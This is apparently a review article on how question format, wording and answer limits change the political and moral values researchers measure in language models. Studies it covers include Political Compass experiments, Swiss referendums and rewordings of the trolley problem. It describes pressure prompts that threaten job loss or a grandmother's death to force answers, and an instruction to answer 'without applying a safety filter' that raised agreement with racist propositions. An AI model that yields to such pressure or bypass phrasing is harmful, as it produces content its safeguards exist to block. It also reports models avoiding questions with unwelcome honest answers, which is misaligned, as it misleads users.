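# Prompt format and the choice of contexts in studies of language-model values

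## What is measured when a language model is asked about its values

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing which words are likely to come next and writing them one after another. Companies train the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer questions and carry out instructions. For several years, researchers have asked these models the questions that pollsters and psychologists ask people, such as whether the rich pay too much tax, whether one may sacrifice one life to save five, and how important family is. They publish the answers as findings about the models' values, opinions or preferences. Much of this work stems from a worry that a politically slanted model could shift the views of the millions of people who use it.

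A language model's answers about its values depend on how the questions are asked. A model that agrees with a proposition on a questionnaire may argue against it in an essay, and researchers disagree about how to interpret this. In this report, the *format* of a prompt (the text someone sends to the model) is how the question is presented and how the model is to answer it, including the options, their order, their labels and any limit on length, but not the subject of the question. A *context* is a class of prompts within which someone claims the model holds a single value or preference.

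### Stated values and choices within a task

Researchers cannot look up a model's values, so they infer them from its output. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines a measured value as the probability distribution a model assigns to the answer options of a value-related question. For example, if a model is asked how important family is and assigns 70 per cent probability to "very important", that figure is part of the measurement. The definition is deliberately minimal and does not require the model to have beliefs or feelings.

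An answer of this kind is a *stated* preference. The term comes from economics, where what people say they prefer often differs from what they choose, and the preferences shown by their choices are called *revealed* preferences. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied both terms to language models, calling a model's answers to abstract questions about principles its stated preferences and its decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios its revealed preferences. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) use the terms the same way in *Mind the Gap*. They ask models to rank 16 values pair by pair in the abstract, then infer a second ranking from the models' decisions in 3,000 written dilemmas.

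In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object to written dilemmas because a model told that it controls a runaway trolley faces a hypothetical case and has no good reason to think the case is real. In their experiments, the model names its choice on the first line and then has to do what it chose. Twenty models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same chore, between two questions to answer, and between two pieces of professional work to begin. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them leave aside whether a model feels anything. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, a tendency that asking them directly about honesty would probably not reveal.

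The objection to the trolley problem seems right, but the remedy rests on an assumption. In experiments with people, real stakes give participants a reason to choose as they truly prefer, and it is unclear whether sorting a long list gives a language model such a reason. Still, the difference between what a model says and what it chooses matters in practice. Shen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with the same models' ratings of actions in matching everyday situations, such as taking in an elderly parent or finding a care home. The correlation was between 0.1 and 0.3 in most cases, although the actions were hypothetical.

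### Ways of asking

The most common format is the agree/disagree scale. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which makes answers easy to compare as numbers. Unlike that scale, the Political Compass Test, a popular web questionnaire of 62 propositions, has four options and no midpoint, so every answer takes a side. Both kinds of scale are subject to what survey researchers call acquiescence, a tendency to agree whatever the statement says. *Framing the Narrative* therefore also collected free-text answers.

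Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a "yes" to a yes/no question is at once a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options, so a researcher who sees only the "yes" cannot tell which of the three led the model to choose it.

A *forced choice* offers no neutral option and no way to decline. Researchers often add an *answer constraint*, a rule such as "pick one option", to make the model comply. Many preference studies use forced choices between two outcomes. From a large set of such pairs, a researcher can fit a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. However, a forced choice makes an indifferent model look as if it has a preference. When Mahajan and colleagues added "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as options in abstract comparisons of values, each of their 24 models chose one of the two in between 48 and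 100 per cent of cases. Allowing these answers may leave too few decisive ones to produce a ranking, as happened with some of the models.

An *open-ended answer* is free text, which a person or another model later codes for the position it takes. Survey methodologists recommend open questions when the full range of possible answers is unknown, a point that *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) applies to language models. Coding was reliable in two studies. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 sort free-text answers from two models into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". On 200 answers that two of the researchers had also labelled by hand, GPT-4 matched the human labels for 99 per cent of one model's answers and all of the other's. Huang had judge models from two different families read free-text decisions on moral dilemmas, and they agreed on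 99.3 per cent of the answers that both scored. Both studies asked the model to choose a side, which made its answers fairly easy to code.

The whole procedure, from the wording of the question to the rule for scoring the reply, is the *instrument*.

### Why repeated runs differ

Ask a model the same question twice and the answers may differ, because most systems choose words partly by lot. Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a raw score *z*, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

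p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here *T* is the temperature, which the person running the model can usually set. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The leading token has a probability of 0.64 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.45 at 2. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A model that gives "agree" a probability of two thirds and "disagree" one third will therefore answer "disagree" in about a third of runs, even though the model and the question are the same each time.

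If the company that runs the model makes the probabilities available, a researcher can avoid random sampling by reading the probabilities of the option letters directly or by scoring each complete answer. Otherwise, the researcher samples several replies and counts how often each option appears. Counting can miss less likely options. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a 10 per cent probability has an 81 per cent chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. They found that answers from all three methods varied when they changed the style of the prompt.

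Even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the top-scoring token, repeated runs of the same prompt often produce different texts. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and collaborators sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This can slightly change a sum, and so change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. When the team used routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

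This sort of numerical drift should matter little when a model clearly favors one answer and replies with a single letter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the drift in single tokens and found a significant effect for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1. Short answers are also less affected because they contain fewer tokens that could change.

Sampling is the larger source of noise, but its effect is limited. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about responsibility in health care to 19 model configurations, ten times under each condition. The most common answer recurred in a median of 63 to 84 per cent of runs, depending on the question, where blind guessing would give 14 or 20 per cent. One run is therefore a poor guide to a model's usual answer, but ten are a decent guide. Repetition does not remove the effects of the prompt itself. *Prompt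 Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) set the temperature to zero and varied wording, layout, labels and option order. On average, 79 per cent of the variants of an opinion question produced that question's majority answer, against 85 per cent for factual questions.

Some replies contain no answer to count. Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies in which models had failed to pick an option. Only 6 per cent were outright refusals, while 63 per cent argued both sides. Researchers handle such replies differently. Mahajan and colleagues drop neutral answers from their rankings, Shen and colleagues spread a missing answer evenly over all the options, and Huang records "no clear commitment" as a separate result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, counts the handling of refusals among the choices that can substantially change a result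 and that a researcher can easily adjust after seeing the data.

### One flip, three readings

In January 2024 Röttger and colleagues put the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test to two models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They used ten wordings of a multiple-choice question and ten writing tasks, such as a post for a personal blog. On one proposition Mistral agreed under every multiple-choice wording and disagreed in every piece of free text. The majority answer changed from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text on 23 of the propositions for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5, and never changed the other way. Both models are long out of date, but Huang tested ten 2026-era models in 23 configurations and found some bias from the form of the response in every configuration.

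Mistral's flip does not look like random noise. If the model had no settled answer and each prompt were a fresh draw, a new prompt could produce either answer, whatever its format. Ten agreements followed by ten disagreements would then come up about once in a million tries, if every answer were a coin toss. That figure overstates the case against chance, because the ten wordings are near-copies of one another and Röttger and colleagues picked the proposition as an illustration. But they ran the models at temperature zero, and dozens of flips that all go one way are hard to explain by chance.

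The flip may instead be an *artefact of the instrument*. The four options may bias the model towards "agree", or the request for an opinion piece may bias it towards dissent. Each format should then shift the model's answers in the same direction on other subjects. If the four options are responsible, the model will also tend to agree with the opposite proposition when given the same options.

The remaining reading is that the model holds *different values in different contexts*, one set when it fills in a questionnaire and another when it writes for an audience. Writing a blog post would then be a *deployment context*, a task in which the value question happens to arise. A statement of the form "in context A the model values X, in context B it values Y" is a *context-indexed claim*. If such a claim is true, the model's answer should change with the task but stay the same when only the format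 changes.

The blog prompt changed both the format and the task, so the original experiment cannot distinguish an artefact of the format from an effect of the context. New prompts could. The table shows what one version of each reading predicts for Mistral's proposition.

| New prompt | Random noise | Artefact: the four options pull towards "agree" | Context: blog writing has its own value |
|---|---|---|---|
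| The same multiple-choice question, reworded | either answer | agree | agree |
| The opposite proposition, multiple choice | either answer | agree | disagree |
| Multiple choice, as a step in writing the blog post | either answer | agree | disagree |
| Free-text answer to the bare question, no blog | either answer | disagree | agree |

Röttger and colleagues found that a model gave the same opinion on some propositions however they prompted it, while on others prompting looked more like sampling from a spread of opinions. They advise researchers to limit claims to the settings tested. A more fundamental disagreement is over which effects of format count as artefacts. Kamal and colleagues suggest that a model may treat wording, labels or option order as evidence about how it should respond, in which case changing the format starts to resemble changing the context. Huang treats the form of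 the response as part of the instrument and holds that researchers can measure the judgment separately. In Huang's study, stances read from free text closely tracked the same models' numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. This is good evidence that something stable underlies both forms of response, at least on the well-known moral dilemmas Huang used.

### Predictions on record

A prediction about a new prompt is much stronger evidence if the researcher made it before seeing the answer. *Preregistration* is a public, dated record of a study's hypotheses, materials and planned analysis, which the researcher files before collecting the data. Medicine adopted the practice early, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Psychology and related fields followed after a crisis of confidence. When researchers in a large 2015 project repeated published psychology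 studies, only 36 per cent of the repeats found statistically significant results, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. Vaccaro wants researchers to preregister experiments on AI models too, with a record that includes the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and the number of prompts they tried beforehand.

The record lets readers distinguish *confirmatory* work, which tests a prediction the researcher fixed in advance, from *exploratory* work, which searches the data for patterns to test later. Reading through Mistral's answers and noticing that the model dissents whenever it writes for an audience is exploratory. If the researcher writes that pattern down as a prediction, and only then collects answers to prompts for speeches and newspaper columns that nobody has run yet, the second step is confirmatory, and the prediction can fail. Vaccaro accepts exploratory work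 and asks only that researchers label it.

For a context-indexed claim, the record must include a rule for sorting prompts into contexts, which the other two readings don't need. Suppose the next prompt asks for a podcast script with a multiple-choice quiz in the middle, and the model agrees with the proposition. This counts as a success for the claim if the researcher groups the script with the questionnaires, but as a failure if they group it with the blog posts. The result can therefore depend on who decides which prompts belong to the same context, and on whether that person decides before or after reading the answers.

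## How limits on the answer change measured political positions

Researchers have put the same political propositions to dozens of language models in many different ways, so political questionnaires are useful for seeing how much format matters. The Political Compass Test is one of the most widely used.

### The Political Compass Test

The test has been on the web since 2001. It has 62 single-sentence propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", about the economy, the respondent's country, religion, sex and personal values. Respondents answer each one on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the website weights the answers and converts them into two scores between −10 and +10. One score runs from left to right on economics, and the other runs from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. Together they place the respondent in one of four quadrants.

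The weights are secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear formula to the resulting scores. They found that 18 propositions count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. On average, switching from one extreme option to the other on an economic item moves the economic score by 1.11 points, while the same switch on a social item moves the social score by only 0.47.

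The social items are also unbalanced, because agreement moves the score one way on 31 of them and the other way on 12. A respondent who ticked "strongly disagree" throughout would score zero on economics and 4.4 points from the centre on the social scale. A model's habit of agreeing, disagreeing or choosing the first option can therefore be measured as a political position.

### Taking away the forced choice

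Röttger and colleagues began by reviewing how others had used the test. As of February 2024, they found 12 articles that gave it to a language model, and ten used a prompt meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options. One team described such a prompt as giving the model freedom to "manifest its inherent biases", and another needed answers that it could score. Only three articles tested robustness other than by repeating the same prompts. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested no other model.

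Röttger and colleagues then gave the test to ten models with the four options but no instruction to choose one. They counted an answer as valid if it settled on one option. None of the four GPT models gave more than one valid answer out of 62. The three Llama 2 models gave valid answers between 6.5 and 45.2 per cent of the time. The two versions of Mistral 7B had the highest rates of valid answers, but still failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. Of the invalid answers that the researchers read, 95 per cent contained a statement that the model could not express an opinion.

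Röttger and colleagues then tested five levels of pressure to choose an answer, starting with the bare question. At the second level they told the model to answer only with the label, and at the third they added that it had to pick one of the four options. At the fourth they added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and at the fifth that the user's grandmother would also die. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers at any level, while GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time once there was any pressure. The older Mistral version complied every time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the threats appeared. A study that keeps only valid answers may therefore exclude some models entirely and compare the rest under different amounts of pressure.

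Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes sides only when forced to, the side it takes is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. The same objection applies to studies that force models to choose whose lives to save. A reasonable reply is that a person who says "it depends" may still lean one way, and a forced choice can reveal a weak leaning. But such a leaning should persist when the researcher asks in a different way.

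### Ten wordings and ten writing tasks

Röttger and colleagues gave ten wordings of a multiple-choice prompt to Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that had given the most valid answers. The wordings differ only in the opening question, which might ask "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion", so comparing the responses shows whether that phrasing changes the measured political position. Every prompt kept the threat about the lost job.

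Mistral's economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5 when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective". GPT-3.5's economic and social scores moved from −1.5 and −1.9 to −3.2 and −4.4 when the prompt asked it to state its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the propositions. Each shift is a straight-line distance of about three points, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website before the 2020 election. The two candidates were close together on scales 20 points long, so the comparison makes the shifts sound larger than they are. The inconsistency of individual answers is more worrying. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually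 immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view".

The writing tasks turned many agreements into disagreements, and Röttger and colleagues checked whether the changes had a political direction. On economic items, 66.6 per cent of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0 per cent of Mistral's went from left to right. On social items, 84.6 and 69.2 per cent respectively went from authoritarian to libertarian. The researchers concluded that both models were generally more right-leaning and libertarian in free text.

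This is weak evidence for a change of ideology. The percentages are consistent with small counts, four in six and seven in ten for the economic items, and 11 in 13 and nine in 13 for the social ones. Agreement is scored in the same direction on nearly three quarters of the social items, so a model that tended to disagree with everything would produce a split much like Mistral's without any change in its politics. Of the two models' open-ended answers that the researchers labelled by hand, 79 per cent were disagreements. Röttger and colleagues suspect that this tendency made free-text answers look slightly more consistent than multiple-choice ones. Even so, Mistral contradicted itself on ten propositions across the writing tasks, and GPT-3.5 on 13.

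They advised testing models in settings that resemble actual use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a similar approach, using prompts meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### Newer models and more formats

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, ran the same ten wordings on four small open models while varying the temperature and two other settings that govern how a model chooses its words. The settings barely affected the scores. Wording strongly affected the economic score and affected the social score less consistently. They also trained the models further on eight collections of text, half of them political. The non-political texts shifted the scores about as often as the political ones, which is hard to explain if the scores measure political views.

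Debevc and colleagues varied far more of the format, sampling 300 combinations of language, instruction, option order, answer labels and other features for each of eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The choice among 14 languages alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. On average, most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left, the larger ones more clearly.

The smallest model, with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), scored close to zero on both scales. Debevc and colleagues had designed the test so that answers unrelated to a proposition's content would cancel out at the centre. When they checked this model's answers item by item, they found that it gave libertarian-left answers exactly as often as chance would produce. A score that looks moderate can therefore come from a model that is not responding to the propositions at all.

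One prompt used by Debevc and colleagues told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a version of the test where models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this line raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. Agreement that a one-party state has advantages rose by 1.22 steps. Agreement with a proposition about astrology also rose, by 1.20 steps, so the more likely explanation is that the instruction made the models more inclined to agree in general. Debevc and colleagues present these three results as exploratory.

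### Principles and ballots

The experiments above changed the format around the same propositions, but Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, also changed the kind of question. Barmettler first gave 66 models the 75 policy questions that the Swiss website Smartvote asks voters and candidates, such as whether the country should have a national minimum wage, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no in 48 Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, the models read a short summary from the official booklet that Swiss voters receive. Gemini refused to vote on 98 per cent of the referendums in this version, which left eight models.

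On the questionnaire, the models sat close together to the left of the parliament's centre. They agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On the referendums, most of them agreed more with the centrist and centre-right parties. Agreement with the Social Democrats' voting recommendations was 37 percentage points lower than agreement with the party on the questionnaire, while the drop for the centre-right FDP was six points. Barmettler also calculated, for each model, the correlation between a party's left-right position and the model's agreement with it, where a negative figure means that agreement falls as parties get further right. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, although none of the eight referendum correlations was statistically significant on its own. A model's position on the questionnaire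 also did not predict how it voted.

Barmettler favors the explanation that models are more cautious about bills because bills come with costs and trade-offs. Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties do, so a model that rejects more proposals agrees with them less, even if it hasn't adopted any right-wing views. Two models fit this explanation well. Grok voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

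Barmettler calls this aversion to change, but a bias towards the word "no" would produce the same votes on a yes/no ballot, the ambiguity Huang describes. Mistral's votes also depended on the language. It voted yes on 17 per cent of the proposals in German and on 82 per cent of those it answered in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. The Romansh figure rests on about 28 answers because Mistral refused many of the questions, but a stable aversion to change should not depend so much on the language.

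Other explanations are possible. The questionnaire offered four answers, while the ballot offered two. Barmettler argues that merging four options into two could not reverse the order in which a model agrees with the parties, but this addresses only the scoring. Limiting a model to yes or no may also change its answers. The models may also have recalled results from their training data, since GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 97.9 per cent of the referendums. If centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that recalls outcomes will look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy for votes held after a model's release, although there were few such votes. The experiment is good evidence that a lean on a questionnaire need not carry over to concrete decisions, but much weaker evidence about why the two differ.

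### Does forced choice create the left lean?

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) suggests that the left lean often reported in language models may be a product of forced choice. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", to two versions of the model Llama 3.1 8B. One had been trained only to continue text, and the other had also been through alignment training, in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The text-continuation version often responded in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing, while the aligned version produced balanced overviews on every political prompt.

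Tam also tested how the model's internal activity affects its answers. In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in that activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Pushing the version without alignment training along features linked to partisan messages produced partisan text, but the same push left the aligned version's answers balanced. Tam concludes that alignment training had not removed the partisan structure but had disconnected it from what the model writes. If a test requires the model to agree or disagree, it can't give a balanced answer. Tam argues that the side it then takes may just happen to match the answers that the test counts as progressive.

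The argument explains why models take sides on questionnaires when they would otherwise hedge, and it fits what happened when Röttger and colleagues removed the pressure to choose. It explains less well why the answers lean left. If forced choice were the only cause, models should lean right about as often as left. Tam answers that the direction depends on the particular questions, which is possible, but the experiment did not include a forced-choice test. It therefore cannot show that the same model leans left when forced to choose and stays balanced otherwise. It also covers only one small model from 2024.

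Writing tasks offer a better check than forced-choice questions because they let a model argue for both sides. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) report in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* that an American study of this type found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and forced choice cannot explain that result.

A study ahead of Sweden's 2026 election tested six models by combining 107 policy propositions with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and letters. When the prompt did not ask for a positive or negative text, the ChatGPT model wrote mostly neutral or balanced texts on 77 of the 107 propositions, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. This support has no single political direction, since some propositions are left-wing and others right-wing. Some of it may come from the prompts, because one example of a "neutral"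 task is an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

Bruinsma and colleagues then compared each model's texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models' texts were closest to the Social Democrats, but often by tiny margins, and no difference between parties remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the contrast with America reflects Sweden's more left-leaning politics. If so, any measured lean depends partly on which parties a study uses for comparison.

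### The Washington Post's 30-word test

The most widely read test of 2026 limited the length of answers instead of forcing a choice. In June, the *Washington Post* asked six AI models political questions designed by researchers and required them to answer each in 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The table combines the percentages from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* with the model names from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

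| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 gave one answer that was only right-leaning, which made up 3 per cent of its total, so there were about 30 questions. In the first column, Claude and Grok therefore differ by one answer, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by about 22.

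*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the *Post* also required ninth-grade language, and that hardly any real users impose such limits. The 30-word limit could well matter, because it leaves about 15 words for each of two positions, and a model that would set out both sides at length may drop one. But Gemini fitted both into 93 per cent of its answers, so the limit did not make one-sided answers unavoidable. The limit may have increased the share of one-sided answers, but it does not explain why GPT-5.5 nearly always dropped the right-leaning argument.

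The Decoder points out a separate problem with the scoring, which is that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. One question, for example, asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Omitting that argument is rather different from omitting one for lower taxes.

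The *Post* also checked that the models answered consistently. Repeating a question under the same instructions shows that the first answer was not a fluke. It cannot show that a different format would produce the same answer. Debevc and colleagues use a standard formula that separates the two:

Var(C) = E_s[Var(C | s)] + Var_s(E[C | s])

Here *C* is the measured score and *s* is one version of the prompt. The first term is the average spread of the scores when the prompt stays the same. The second is the spread of the average score across versions of the prompt. Repeating a prompt measures only the first term. All of the *Post*'s prompts had the 30-word limit, so repeating them could not show how the limit affected the answers. For example, a model that always cuts the right-leaning argument when space is short would still pass the consistency check.

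Experiments have shown that an answer format can make models more consistent when a question is repeated but less consistent when its wording changes. *Framing the Narrative* compared multiple choice with free text on ten political topics. Models repeated their answers more reliably in multiple choice. But when the researchers replaced a politically loaded term with its rival, such as "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented migrants", the seven open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) switched sides in 24.0 per cent of multiple-choice pairs and only 9.8 per cent of free-text pairs. The free-text figure ranges from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent depending on which model judges the answers, but it stays below the multiple-choice figure. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that framing would have stronger effects in free text, but for loaded terms, nine of the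 ten models they tested showed stronger effects in multiple choice.

Lowering the temperature can also make answers look more stable than they are. Debevc and colleagues found that it made their larger models' answers to a given prompt more uniform, but the total variation stayed about the same because the answers became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When they switched on the reasoning mode of the Qwen models, the scores varied less from prompt to prompt, but the average economic score moved 0.33 points to the left.

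### Direction, position and single answers

Defenders of the questionnaires point out that they often agree on the direction of models' political bias. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) collected more than 260 million answers to the Political Compass Test and considered free-text answers impractical at that scale. They justify the fixed options by citing a 2024 study by David Rozado, which found that models' political biases stay consistent in direction. Barmettler summarises Rozado's work as finding models left of centre across 15 political tests and 24 models. Barmettler also cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 96.3 per cent of models landed in the libertarian-left quadrant. In that study, the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and the phrasing of the question explained less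 than 2 per cent. Röttger and colleagues' experiments, which are among the most critical of the test, also support part of this case, because Mistral and GPT-3.5 stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings.

A model's political scores can keep the same direction while its individual answers change, because each score adds up dozens of items. In Debevc and colleagues' tests, the largest Gemma model's most likely answer was in the libertarian direction on about 70 per cent of the social items, where chance would give 50. If each of the 43 items independently had a 70 per cent chance of a libertarian answer, most answers would be libertarian in more than 99 per cent of tests, so the quadrant would hardly ever change. But about 13 answers would go the other way in each test, and not always on the same items, so the answer to any one question would be a poor guide to its answer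 in the next test.

The strength of the lean is less reliable than its direction. In one of the 12 early studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, GPT-3.5 stayed on the libertarian left when the researchers negated the propositions, but it scored much closer to the centre. In Röttger and colleagues' own experiment, changing the verb in the question doubled the model's economic score. Single answers are the least reliable. *Framing the Narrative* found that multiple-choice and free-text answers from the same open-weight model fell on the same side of the political scale in only 70.6 per cent of matched cases.

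Consistent results across 15 tests are also weaker evidence of a left-wing lean than the number of tests suggests. Political questionnaires mostly have respondents judge short, abstract statements, and many force a choice. Fifteen such tests are more like one test repeated 15 times than 15 independent tests, and a bias caused by the shared format would appear in all of them. Evidence from other kinds of task is more informative, but so far it is mixed. The left-wing lean appeared in American writing tasks and was too small to establish in Swedish ones, while positions on the Swiss ballots were centrist.

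## How wording, order and response length change moral verdicts

Research on moral judgment often relies on one famous dilemma rather than the dozens of items in a political questionnaire, so a change of wording can reverse the whole result.

### Rewording the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Researchers call the answer that saves more lives "utilitarian", after the moral theory that judges actions by their consequences. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked whether smarter models become more utilitarian. They reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, gave the utilitarian answer far more often than GPT-4o, which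 does not. Their trolley prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer only yes or no and give the number of people who would die.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, sent the same prompts 1,000 times each to four OpenAI models. On the trolley problem, GPT-4o answered yes 30.3 per cent of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini every time, which fits the original finding. But GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before answering, answered yes 99.2 per cent of the time.

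Himmelreich then varied the wording and sent each version 100 times. The table shows the percentages for the trolley problem. "No verdict" covers refusals and replies that discuss the dilemma without choosing.

| Trolley prompt | GPT-4o: yes | GPT-4o: no | GPT-4o: no verdict | GPT-4o-mini: yes | o3-mini: yes | o3: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 17 | 69 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14 | 14 | 72 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
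| Dilemma described in full | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| "Should you pull the lever?" | 38 | 59 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 96 |

Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o scored low because the request for advice triggered safety refusals, and that all four models give utilitarian answers when the wording doesn't trigger them. That explanation doesn't fit the "Should you" prompt, which removed nearly all the refusals but still led GPT-4o to answer "no" more often than "yes". The wording therefore affected which verdict the model gave as well as whether it gave one. The two prompts that brought GPT-4o close to 100 per cent also omit the request for the number of deaths, so they changed more than one thing.

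GPT-4o-mini is a weaker counterexample to the original study than it appears. When Himmelreich asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, the model still answered yes 91 times out of 100. It answered no to the original footbridge prompt 93 times out of 100, so it does not always answer yes, but its trolley answers may reflect a bias toward "yes" more than a judgment about saving lives.

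The footbridge results partly support Pfeffer and colleagues. Across all four wordings, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the person. The reasoning models mostly refused the original prompt, but when the prompt described the dilemma in full, o3-mini's yes answers rose from 2 to 71 per cent and o3's from 5 to 43. GPT-4o-mini said yes at most 7 per cent of the time when asked whether to push, but 92 per cent when asked whether pushing was morally permissible. Himmelreich treats these questions as different ways of measuring one disposition. But a person can think an act is permissible and still advise against it, so the jump may reflect a real difference between the questions.

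### Refusals and the date of the test

GPT-4o's answers also changed when the wording stayed the same. It answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30.3 per cent of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14 per cent on 14 March, although OpenAI's system reported the same model version on both days. The rate barely changed within the first session. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or server software, but did not record the identifier that might have revealed such a change.

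Most of the change was that GPT-4o gave a verdict less often, with the share of replies without one rising from 49 to 69 per cent. Among the replies that did give a verdict, the share saying "yes" was 59 per cent on the first date and 45 per cent (14 out of 31) on the second, a difference that chance could explain. A researcher who counted every reply other than "yes" as a rejection of the utilitarian answer would have concluded that GPT-4o had become less utilitarian in nine days.

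Himmelreich argues that a refusal is not a moral verdict and that researchers should analyse refusals separately. Of the 1,000 trolley replies from 5 March, 436 contained refusal language, but 299 of these went on to discuss the dilemma. Declining to advise on killing could itself be a moral stance, perhaps one that the developer intended. Himmelreich answers this objection by pointing out that the refusal rate shifted between the two dates, but an unstable response could still have a moral basis.

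Better evidence comes from experiments that make refusals appear or disappear without changing the dilemma. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 forced choices between two values, and it declined to choose in 85 of 720 replies. When they added general instructions of the kind developers give AI agents, it declined in none. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that many apparent refusals were answers in the wrong format, though this was an informal observation.

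### How a yes/no question pulls the answer

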